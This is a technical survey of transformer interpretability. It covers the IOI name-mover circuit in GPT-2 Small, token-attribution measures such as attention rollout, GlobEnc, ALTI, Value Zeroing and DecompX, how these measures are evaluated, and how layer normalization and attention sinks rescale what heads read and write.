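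Large models show a similar separation between what varies most and what determines the next token. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the unembedding direction of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the residual stream varied most between prompts. On prompts with a one-token answer, the part of the stream most closely tied to the prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Interventions on the rest of the stream also disrupted the text that the models produced.

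Csordás and colleagues tested more directly whether length tracks importance, by skipping one layer of Llama at a time. The layers in the second half add relatively little to the residual stream, and skipping them barely changed what later layers computed. But they mattered about as much as the early layers for the prediction at the current position, though their effect on predictions at later positions was much smaller.

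Length does set an upper limit. The direct effect of a write a on a logit with direction w is at most ‖w‖ · ‖a‖ / σ, so a write with almost no length can't have much direct effect. This does occur in practice. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SinkRouter*, studied heads that give most of their attention weight to the first token of a text. In the models they examined, including Llama 3.1 8B, the value vector of that token has a length close to zero. If a head gives it a weight of at least 1 − δ, its weighted value vectors add up to a length of at most

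ε + δV

where ε is the length of the first token's value vector and V is the largest length among the others. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and V = 1, the limit is 0.06. Liu and colleagues built a system that predicts when groups of heads will do this and replaces their output with zero. It kept accuracy competitive and ran up to twice as fast on very long texts.

A write of nearly zero length is therefore good evidence that a head does little at that position, but a write that is much shorter than the stream, say a fifth as long, isn't short enough to show this.

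### The name-mover heads

The best-known example of heads that determine a prediction comes from GPT-2 Small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

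GPT-2 Small makes its prediction at the last token, "to", and nothing about that word favours Mary over John. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through other heads. Only a few of the 144 heads had a large effect. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) considerably reduced the logit difference.

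These three name-mover heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues took the stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value-output map and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

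Each of these writes is probably short compared with the residual stream, because it comes from one of 12 heads in its layer and at least nine layers have already added to the stream. The experiment measured effects on logits and not the lengths of the writes, so it can't confirm this. It does show that the model's answer depends on the direction in which a few heads write.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 show the importance of direction even more clearly. They also attend to the names, but they write against the direction of the name they attend to, which lowers its logit. An attention map or a list of write lengths could look the same for these heads as for the name movers, although they have the opposite effect on the answer.

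A head can help decide the answer in a normal run without being indispensable. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A small effect from removal therefore doesn't show that a head contributed little in the original run.

### Own stream and own word

From the second layer on, a token's vector in GPT-2 Small already contains context, as it does in BERT, so the vector can dominate without the token's own word dominating. *Sightline* (2026) builds on the fact that attention is the only operation in such a model that moves information between positions, while normalization and MLPs work on each position separately. Any information about Mary or John in the residual stream at "to" must therefore have arrived through an earlier head.

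When the name movers in layer 9 run, the residual stream at "to" is the sum of two embeddings, 108 head outputs, 9 MLP outputs and 9 constants. A context-mixing ratio for that layer would count this whole sum as the token's own part.

The growth figures show roughly how little of the original vector is left by the end. If the standard deviation is about 2 after the first layer and 16 after the last, the later layers must have added a vector whose standard deviation is at least 14, seven times that of the vector they started from. Some of this addition comes from MLPs processing the word itself, so not all of it is context.

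In the name task, the context already in the stream at "to" also determines where the name movers attend. Each name mover computes its query from that stream, and the useful content of the query comes from four heads in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject of the second clause, here John. At "to", they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write information about that name and the position of its first occurrence. When the researchers replaced this information with information from unrelated sentences, the name movers gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

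Earlier heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and write this into the residual stream there. The S-inhibition heads get the position of the first "John" from what was written at the second, rather than by attending to the first. The information therefore moves between positions at least twice before a name mover uses it.

Wang and colleagues used this account to construct sentences that mislead the model. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should disrupt it. Every prompt still ended in "to", but adding a sentence that mentions Mary a second time lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the difference was 3.64.

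The S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing what later heads do. Comparing the length of a head's output with that of the final residual stream can't capture this indirect effect. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, measured an indirect effect for an early MLP in GPT-2 Small. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as who owns Yahoo! Tech, and replaced the first-layer MLP's output at the last position with its output from another prompt. In one example, the correct answer "Yahoo" dropped from first place to 95th.

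They then repeated the replacement over 500 pairs of prompts while holding the late attention layers and MLPs at their original outputs for that position. Holding these outputs fixed removed 82% of the replacement's effect on the model's output. The first MLP adds its output when the residual stream vector is shortest, and that output makes up a much smaller share of the stream by the last layer. But most of its influence came from how later components responded to it, and the late MLPs accounted for more of this influence than the late attention layers.

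## How can a measure of token contribution include the residual path?

The context-mixing ratio describes one attention block at a time, and it counts everything that arrives through the residual connection as the token's own contribution. To attribute a vector to the input tokens, an analyst has to trace it back through the attention heads and residual connection in every layer. Several measures do this, but they differ in how much weight they give the residual connection in each layer, how they treat the scale σ, and whether they reduce each token's contribution to a single number before the next layer.

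### Multiplying the layers together

The simplest measure is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. It gives every layer a matrix Â, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of position i's new vector credited to position j. Under their equal-split assumption, Â = 0.5A + 0.5I, where A holds the attention weights averaged over heads. For a model with 12 layers, the rollout is the product

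R = Â₁₂ · Â₁₁ · … · Â₁

This multiplication adds up all routes from an input token to a final vector, weighting each route by the product of the shares along it. Rollout uses neither the value-output map nor the scale.

Take two tokens and two layers with the same matrix, in which token 1 has the row (0.6, 0.4) and token 2 the row (0.3, 0.7). After both layers, the row for token 1 is

0.6 · (0.6, 0.4) + 0.4 · (0.3, 0.7) = (0.48, 0.52)

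so token 2 gets slightly more credit for token 1's vector than token 1 does. Now suppose the heads attend exactly as before but each layer mixes in half as much, which gives the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.85). The result is (0.67, 0.33), and token 1 comes out clearly ahead. The assumed residual share can therefore change which token ranks first.

The effect grows with depth. If each layer takes a share m of the vector from other tokens, the route that never leaves the token has a weight of (1 − m)¹² after 12 layers. With m = 0.5 this is about 0.02%. With m = 0.2, close to the average ratio that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT-base, it is about 7%, or 280 times as much. Routes that leave their token at most once carry 0.3% of the total credit in the first case and 27% in the second. (The measured ratio compares lengths and isn't a true share, so these figures only illustrate how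 sensitive the method is.)

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model that they trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The model had six GPT-2-style layers, but without the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones. They compared rollout with blank-out scores, which they computed by replacing one input token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these scores was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. Rollout's advantage was smaller in a comparison with input gradients (0.54 and 0.46), and on a film-review classifier neither method agreed much with the gradients (0.13 and 0.09).

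"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the final vector. Its correlation with blank-out scores (0.70) matched rollout's, and its correlation with gradients (0.61) was higher, but it takes much more computation.

### Measuring the residual share with lengths

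GlobEnc, the 2022 method of Modarressi and colleagues, keeps the multiplication across layers but fills the matrices with measured lengths. For output position i and source position j of a BERT layer, it computes

pᵢⱼ = N₁( Σₕ αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(xⱼ) + [i = j] xᵢ )

qᵢⱼ = N₂( pᵢⱼ )

and enters the length ‖qᵢⱼ‖ in the matrix. The term [i = j] is 1 at the token's own position and 0 elsewhere, so the old vector goes to the token that carried it. N₁ and N₂ are the layer's two normalizations without their shifts, and each divides every part by the scale recorded for the whole sum. GlobEnc follows the residual connection around the MLP but leaves out the MLP's own output, so the parts don't add up to the layer's real output.

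The most direct evidence that the residual share matters comes from a comparison Modarressi and colleagues ran on BERT-base. They multiplied different kinds of matrices across the layers and compared the resulting token scores with a gradient-based score, the length of the gradient times the input embedding. The table gives the average rank correlations for three tasks: judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech.

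| Matrix for each layer | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, equal residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, equal residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GlobEnc (adds both normalizations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Replacing the equal split with a measured residual raised the correlation by 0.32 to 0.43 when the matrices held attention weights, and by 0.18 to 0.25 when they held lengths.

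### Measuring distance instead of length

Ferrando and colleagues used distance because length ignores direction. Their measure, ALTI, gives most credit to the parts that lie closest to the attention block's output. Let y be that output and tⱼ the part of it that comes from token j, including the residual vector if j is the token itself. ALTI computes tⱼ after the first normalization with a frozen scale, as in the 2021 decomposition. The share of token j is

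cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tₖ‖₁)

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries.

The numerator is easiest to understand one coordinate at a time. Where an entry of tⱼ lies between 0 and the corresponding entry of y, the token gains the size of its entry. Where the two have opposite signs, it loses that amount. It also loses some credit where its entry overshoots y. A token whose total is negative gets a share of zero, so ALTI can't show negative contributions. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as in rollout.

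The tests covered BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and averaged the drop in the predicted probability. For BERT on short film reviews, the drop was 0.074 with rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc, 0.223 with the best gradient method and 0.317 with ALTI. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, where a smaller drop is better. The drop was then 0.270 with rollout, 0.125 with GlobEnc and 0.044 with ALTI.

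Adding the layer's second normalization to ALTI barely changed the deletion results. But in the gradient comparison on film reviews, adding the second normalization reversed the steep drop that the first had caused. This suggests that the drop and recovery had more to do with measuring parts by length than with normalization itself, although the two experiments also used different standards.

### Zeroing one token's value vector

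The three measures so far split a recorded sum. Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead compares the layer's output at position i with its output when token j's value vectors are zero:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos( x̃ᵢ , x̃ᵢ without vⱼ )

Here x̃ᵢ is the output of the whole layer, including the MLP. The second run recomputes both scales, so there is no need to freeze them or approximate the MLP.

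The residual vector is present both with and without token j zeroed, so it is not attributed to any token. It affects the measure only because a long residual vector makes the output's direction harder to change. Even when j is the token whose output is being measured, zeroing it removes only what the attention heads read from that position.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of the mixing ratio shows how differently direction affects the measures. The token's own part is (8.5, 0), all the context comes from one other token, and the calculation leaves out the MLP and normalization.

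| Context part | Share by length | ALTI share | Cosine distance after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 19% | 19% | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 19% | 19% | 0.027 |
| (−2, 0) | 19% | 0% | 0 |

Cosine distance measures only changes in direction. Ignoring length matters little in BERT, because normalization fixes the length of the output anyway (apart from the gain), but in GPT-2 the length stays in the residual stream and affects how strongly later normalizations shrink everything else.

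Value Zeroing matrices can be multiplied across all layers, as in rollout, to score input tokens. On grammar sentences in which one word decides the answer, the rank correlation between these scores and blank-out scores was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI, and −0.01 and −0.09 for GlobEnc. Value Zeroing agreed best with the blank-out scores, but the agreement was still weak.

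### Carrying the parts through every layer

Multiplying matrices across layers can credit a token for information that later heads don't read, and more accurate entries don't fix this. Suppose half of a vector's length comes from token B and points along the first coordinate, while the next layer's heads read only the second coordinate. Those heads pass on nothing from B, but the multiplication still gives B half of the credit.

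Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors themselves. They write every token's vector as a sum with one part for each input token, xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ(k), and send each part through the layer separately. For an attention block in BERT, without the biases, the rule is

x′ᵢ(k) = N( xᵢ(k) + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ xⱼ(k) Wᵥʰ Wₒʰ )

There is no need to assume a share for the residual connection, because it passes every part on unchanged. The attention weights and the scale inside N keep their values from the original run. Each bias is split entirely among the input tokens, in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each token's part. The parts then pass through the classifier, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each possible answer. For each answer, the token scores add up to the model's score.

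The MLP requires an approximation because its activation function g acts on the sum of the tokens' contributions. DecompX replaces g with a straight line through the origin whose slope is g(z)/z, where z is the recorded input. The total stays correct, but the split between tokens can be misleading. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a neuron that gets +3 from one token and −4 from another has an input of −1 and an output of 0. The slope is therefore 0 and neither token gets credit, even though the second token prevented the neuron from outputting 3.

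The experiments used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on four classification tasks, and replaced the highest-scoring tokens with [MASK]. For BERT on film reviews, the average drop in probability was 0.307 with GlobEnc, 0.416 with ALTI and 0.627 with DecompX. DecompX also produced the largest drop on the other three tasks.

Some of this lead comes from using the classifier rather than from carrying the parts. When the researchers left out the classifier and scored tokens by the length of their final parts, the drop on film reviews was 0.288, less than with GlobEnc. A fairer comparison is with a version of GlobEnc that also includes the MLP, since neither method uses the classifier. Carrying the parts did better on three tasks (0.591 against 0.533, 0.380 against 0.354, and 0.435 against 0.406) and worse on film reviews (0.288 against 0.326). Multiplying matrices seems to lose information, but on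 film reviews the classifier made a much bigger difference.

### Tracing routes in a decoder

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the first tokens of the text in a decoder, a model such as GPT-2 whose tokens can't attend to later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so credit that reaches it stays there. If all later tokens give half of their attention to the first one, and attention and the residual path contribute equally to each vector, a quarter of the remaining credit moves to the first token in each layer. After 12 layers, the first token holds 1 − 0.75¹² = 97% of the credit. If attention supplied only 20% of each vector, the first token would still hold 72%.

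They recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to, but did not test this. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout, applied to a generative decoder, had an average precision of 23.1 in a question-answering test. The paper's own method, which manipulates attention scores and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

Ferrando and Voita (2024) adapted ALTI to decoders in *Information Flow Routes*. For an attention layer in GPT-2, they split the updated stream vector x′ᵢ into the old vector xᵢ and one term αᵢⱼʰ fʰ(uⱼ) for each head and source token. They compute each term's share with ALTI's distance formula, replacing y with x′ᵢ. This compares the residual connection with each head separately. GPT-2 doesn't normalize the sum, so the layer normalization scale enters only through the normalized source vector uⱼ, where the method holds it constant. The method treats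 the MLP's output as a single term at its own position.

The algorithm starts from the final vector at the position used for the prediction. It keeps every term whose share exceeds a threshold (0.03 or 0.04 in the GPT-2 Small experiments), then repeats the step for the vectors those terms came from. The result is a graph of routes from the input tokens to the prediction. Ferrando and Voita report that the algorithm takes 5 seconds for 50 name-task prompts, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that replaces activations.

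They tested it on GPT-2 Small and a similar model, OPT-125m, and then applied it to Llama 2 7B. On the name task, the routes in GPT-2 Small consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, plus several heads that appear for almost every prompt. Those general heads dropped out when the researchers compared the routes with those for prompts containing three different names. The researchers checked the routes against a known circuit but gave no numerical score. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses the method on multilingual models, also notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching, the replacement technique used for the original circuit.

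In Llama 2, the routes also show that attention and MLPs add almost nothing at some positions. At the first full stop of a text, for example, the residual connection carries the vector nearly unchanged through all but the first and last few layers. Later tokens attend to this position much as they do to the start-of-text marker.

### What counts as a correct score?

Each of these measures did well in its own paper's tests, partly because the papers used different standards. The table shows the results for BERT, with the first three columns taken from film reviews and the last from the grammar sentences.

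| Measure | Correlation with gradients | Drop after deleting tokens | Drop after masking tokens | Correlation with blank-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.24 | 0.074 | – | −0.10 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | 0.174 | 0.307 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | – | 0.317 | 0.416 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | – | – | – | 0.26 |
| DecompX | – | – | 0.627 | – |

GlobEnc agrees well with gradients but not at all with blank-out scores. Results from different papers also can't be compared directly, because switching between deleting and masking changes GlobEnc's score from 0.174 to 0.307.

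**Gradients** take little compute, but they measure the response to a tiny change in the input, not what the token contributed. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* adds that different gradient formulas often disagree. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a method ranked the subject of a verb among its two highest-scoring tokens. For BERT-base, the length of the gradient did so in 78% of cases, and the dot product of gradient and input in 29%. Agreement with a gradient score therefore means little unless its formula is known to work on the model being studied.

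Deleting tokens tests the model's behaviour directly, but it produces texts unlike the training data. Masking tokens instead reduces this problem for BERT, which was trained on texts with [MASK] tokens, but GPT-2 has no such token.

Removing one token at a time, as blank-out does, also underrates tokens that can substitute for each other. Modarressi and colleagues raise this objection against the validation of Value Zeroing. In "The movie was great and amusing", deleting either adjective alone may change nothing, so both get low blank-out scores although the prediction depends on them. Value Zeroing did poorly when they masked many tokens at once in RoBERTa. They concede that this may be partly because they had trained the model as a classifier, whereas the original tests used it to fill in a word.

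*Contribution Weights* (2026) compares four measures on decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It reports that deleting tokens with no meaning of their own distorts the results for measures based on attention weights.

A measure can also score well on a deletion test without taking the question into account. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested several methods on GPT-2 Small with 300 sentences. They set token embeddings to zero one after another, once from the highest-scoring token down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two probability curves. Information Flow Routes scored 0.084 and their own method, UNPACK, scored 0.085, while a random ranking scored −0.001.

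Information Flow Routes doesn't use the output token in its calculation. On name-task prompts with three different names, it gave the third name 7.2% of the credit both for predicting that name and for predicting another one. UNPACK, which passes a chosen logit's value backwards through the model with attention weights and scales frozen, gave 23.9% and 8.7%, respectively. A token that matters for every prediction can score highly in a deletion test without explaining why the model preferred one answer to another.

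Tasks with a known answer avoid some of these problems. Arras and colleagues built such a test from 29,000 sentences of natural text and ran it on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3 models. They used each method to explain why the model scored, for example, a singular verb above a plural one, and counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens the method ranked highest.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
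|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Length of the gradient | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI, splits the logit into what each attention layer and MLP added to the final vector, then uses ALTI's matrices to distribute the attention layers' shares over the input tokens. The MLPs' shares stay at the position of the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit backwards through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Both methods hold the attention weights and the layer normalization scale fixed. AttnLRP holds only the scale fixed and sends some credit back through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

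ALTI-Logit is clearly best on GPT-2 Small by this count, but LRP puts a slightly larger share of its positive credit on the subject (0.37 against 0.34). On Llama, AttnLRP is best by a wide margin. Arras and colleagues can't explain the reversal, because the two architectures have mostly similar components. A good result on GPT-2 Small is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on another model.

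The known answer can also be wrong. An earlier version of this test treated the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81. In natural text, other words may also indicate whether a verb should be singular, so crediting words outside the subject isn't always a mistake.

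Circuits found by replacing activations have the same weakness, because they depend on the text that supplies the replacements. Ferrando and Voita show this with prompts that ask for a year later than a given one. An earlier study had used years ending in "01" as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads with that contrast, since the model still has to avoid "00". When they used "00" instead, the heads involved in the comparison became less important.

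These tests compare scores for input tokens, so they don't check the residual share itself. Two measures can rank the tokens identically but give different estimates of how much of a vector passed along the residual connection.

### Which measures work for GPT-2 Small?

ALTI-Logit and Information Flow Routes work on GPT-2 Small without changes because their formulas are written for pre-norm models. ALTI-Logit scores input tokens for one chosen output, while Information Flow Routes shows which heads carried information to a position.

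GlobEnc's formula doesn't fit, since GPT-2 never normalizes the running vector, and lengths would have to come from the unnormalized sum. Value Zeroing needs no algebra specific to BERT, so an analyst could run it on a decoder, but its published tests used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are all encoders. The rule behind DecompX carries over with one change, which is that the division applies only to what the heads read:

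x′ᵢ(k) = xᵢ(k) + Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʰ N(xⱼ(k)) Wᵥʰ Wₒʰ

Modarressi and colleagues did not test GPT-2 because they lacked the computing resources. *DePass* (2025) applies the same principle to language models. It keeps one part per input token through the layers, then takes the dot product of each final part with the direction of an output token. The resulting scores add up to that token's logit.

Other recent work still uses the older measures. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses GlobEnc and DecompX to decide which words of a prompt a large language model needs. It computes the scores on BERT-type encoders, so they measure importance to the encoder directly and to the larger model only indirectly. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads in rollout for image models, but still adds the identity matrix for the residual connection. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*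 keeps plain rollout because the method stays close to the model's attention matrices, and acknowledges that the scores are the same whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) analyses rollout as a mathematical object, and limits words such as "influence" to what the multiplied matrices encode rather than how the model's vectors change.

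## How does layer normalization rescale what a head reads and writes?

In GPT-2, layer normalization twice rescales whatever a head moves from one token to another. It first divides the source token's vector by the scale σ at that position, before the head reads it. The head then adds its output to the residual stream at the destination, and layer normalization divides that stream by its current σ before each later component reads it.

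Suppose an earlier component added a vector v to the stream at source position j. Let M be the head's value-output map without its constants, and let M also include the centring and gain that come before it. The part of the head's write that comes from v is

αᵢⱼ · vM / σⱼ

A later component that reads position i receives

αᵢⱼ · vM / (σⱼ σ′ᵢ)

before its own centring and gain. Here σ′ᵢ is the scale at position i when that later component runs.

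### Reading

Suppose a feature v has length 3 at two source positions, with σ = 3 at the first and σ = 6 at the second. After normalization, its lengths are 1 and 0.5. If the head gives both positions the same attention weight, it moves twice as much of v from the first as from the second, although the residual stream contains the same amount at both.

The scale also affects where a head attends. Kamoda and colleagues rewrote GPT-2's attention score, before the division by 8 and the softmax, as

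sᵢⱼ = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ / (σᵢ σⱼ) + b xⱼᵀ / σⱼ

W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from its query bias, a learned constant added to every query. The expression omits terms that are equal for all source tokens, because they don't affect the softmax. The source scale σⱼ divides both remaining terms, but the destination scale σᵢ divides only the first. If the residual stream vector at position i gets longer while the content the head compares stays the same, the comparison term shrinks and the query bias matters relatively more.

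### Writing

Suppose a head adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream at one position. If the next component reads that position with σ = 4, it receives the vector with a length of 2 / 4 = 0.5. A few layers later, σ may be 10, and a component there receives the vector with a length of 2 / 10 = 0.2, although its length in the stream is still 2. After GPT-2 Small's last layer, the average σ is nearly 16, so the unembedding receives the vector with a length of about 0.125.

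A head at another position that attends to position i applies the same division, where σ′ᵢ is the scale of the source token.

### What the scale can reorder

At one position, a given reader divides all writes by the same number. The scale alone therefore can't change which head ranks first there. Once the positions differ, it can:

| Situation | Head A, write of length 2 | Head B, write of length 3 |
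|---|---|---|
| Same position, reader with σ = 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Same position, reader with σ = 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| σ = 4 at A's position, σ = 10 at B's | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last row also applies when comparing the same head across two prompts. The head can write a longer vector in the first prompt than in the second and still contribute less to the prediction in the first.

A ranking of heads from different layers means little unless the analyst says which component is reading their writes. Suppose heads A and B write vectors of lengths 2 and 3 at the same position, A in an early layer where the next component has σ = 4 and B in a late layer where the next component has σ = 10. Divided by those values, A's write is larger, with length 0.5 compared with 0.3 for B's. But before the unembedding, the final layer normalization divides both writes by the same σ. If that σ is 16, their lengths are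 0.125 and 0.19, so B's write is larger.

If the analyst ranks heads by the length of what they write, the gain can change the order even at one position and for one reader. Suppose head A writes (2, 0) and head B writes (0, 1.5). Ignoring centring, a gain of 0.5 on the first coordinate and 1.2 on the second makes the lengths 1.0 and 1.8, so B overtakes A. The next normalization has a different gain and may restore the original order. Ranking heads by their effect on a particular logit avoids this ambiguity, because the gain enters the dot product that gives the effect once, whether the analyst counts it as part of the normalization or moves it into the weights.

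### The derivative of the normalization step

Dividing all parts of the stream by a recorded σ splits up the result of a finished run. Describing the effect of a small change to the stream requires the derivative, because σ would change too.

Let c be the centred stream vector with d entries, z = c / σ its normalized version, and δ a small change to c. The scale is the square root of c · c / d, so it changes by (z · δ) / d. By the quotient rule, the normalized vector changes by

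(1/σ) · ( δ − z (z · δ) / d )

The term after the minus sign is the part of δ that lies along z, because z has a length of √d. With centring included, the derivative is the matrix

J = (1/σ) (I − zzᵀ/d) (I − 11ᵀ/d)

where **1** (written 1 in the formula) is the vector of ones. Xiong and colleagues already calculated this derivative in 2020 in order to study training, and *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) gives it in this form. *KiteNorm* (2026) contains a proof that the two brackets together are an orthogonal projection. They remove the direction of ones and the direction of the centred stream, and leave everything at right angles to both unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, 766 of the 768 dimensions get through, each divided by σ.

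The stream direction drops out because if c grows by 10%, so does σ, and c / σ stays the same. The cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant ε to the variance. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps ε in the derivation and finds that a fraction ε / (variance + ε) of a change along the stream survives. With GPT-2's ε of 0.00001 and σ = 2, that fraction is 2.5 parts in a million.

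In the four-dimensional example from the first section, the stream (8, 2, 0, −6) is the sum of the token's own vector and the writes from sources A and B, and its scale is 5.

| Part | Length after centring | Length after division by the recorded scale | First-order effect on the normalized vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own vector | 9.35 | 1.87 | 0.29 |
| From source A | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
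| From source B | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The token's own vector makes up most of the stream, so it points in almost the same direction and loses about 85% of its length in the projection. B's write is nearly perpendicular to the stream and keeps almost all of its length. In the last column, B's write is therefore slightly larger than the token's own vector, which was more than five times as long before the projection.

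The last column can't be used to divide credit among the parts, because the three first-order effects, as vectors, add up to zero. Increasing all three parts in proportion only makes the stream longer, and normalization removes that change. The parts divided by the recorded scale add up to the normalized vector, so that column measures how much of the result each part makes up. The last column measures how the result would respond to a little more of each part.

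In GPT-2, a head's write in the same direction as the stream can still affect later computation. *Transforming Rank* (2026) points out that in a pre-norm model the projection acts only on what a component reads, while in a post-norm model it acts on the whole sum, including the residual connection. GPT-2 is pre-norm, so the write stays in the stream and makes it longer. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a head adds (2, 0), then, ignoring centring, the next component receives the same normalized input as before and writes the same output, say (0, 5). But the stream is now (12, 5) instead of (10, 5). After division by the new length, the second coordinate, which holds the later component's write, is 14% smaller than it would have been without the head's write.

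Derivatives matter in practice because attribution patching uses them to estimate quickly what would happen if an analyst replaced one activation with another. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that these estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalization. Most of the error therefore probably comes from other nonlinear steps rather than from the vanishing derivative along the stream, which had seemed an obvious source.

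### How much does σ vary between positions?

Comparisons across positions and prompts would be safe if σ were the same everywhere at a given layer, and for ordinary tokens in GPT-2 it nearly is. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, reports that σ doesn't vary a lot from text to text, except at the first position of a prompt and at the end-of-text token that separates documents, where it tends to be much larger.

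Heimersheim wanted to replace σ with constants. He started with two for each normalization, the average σ over first positions and the average over all later positions, both estimated from 16 prompts. He also used the first-position constant, the larger of the two, for end-of-text tokens, but only in the copy of the normalization that feeds the value vectors, which was more sensitive to a fixed scale than the copy for queries and keys. In an earlier post for Apollo Research, he doubts that the first-position average fits end-of-text tokens well, so first positions and end-of-text tokens probably have different scales.

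Baroni and colleagues measured the vector at the first position in GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, on 1,000 texts of up to 512 tokens. Its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the attention step of layer 3. If the average entry is near zero, dividing by √1,024 = 32 gives a σ of roughly 16 before the jump and 113 after it. Vectors at other positions are shorter by nearly a factor of ten, which suggests a σ somewhat above 11. A write of length 2 would reach a reader with a length of up to 0.18 at an ordinary position and less than 0.02 at the first.

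Newer models show the same pattern. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), the vector at the first position reaches a length of 593 in Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in Mistral-7B, about 14 times the length at later positions in the same layer. These lengths were identical across eight prompts because each prompt began with the same start-of-text marker, which can attend only to itself and so is unaffected by the text that follows.

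An average over all positions mixes these two very different scales, so an analyst who compares writes across positions should treat the first position separately.

### Why is the first vector so long?

The long vector is closely tied to the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to put most of their weight on the first token regardless of its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the connection in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mostly MLPs, add enormous values to a few coordinates of the first token's vector. These values remain in the stream until blocks near the end add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. More than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger this when placed first, so position matters far more than which token it is. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that the large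 values appear abruptly in one layer.

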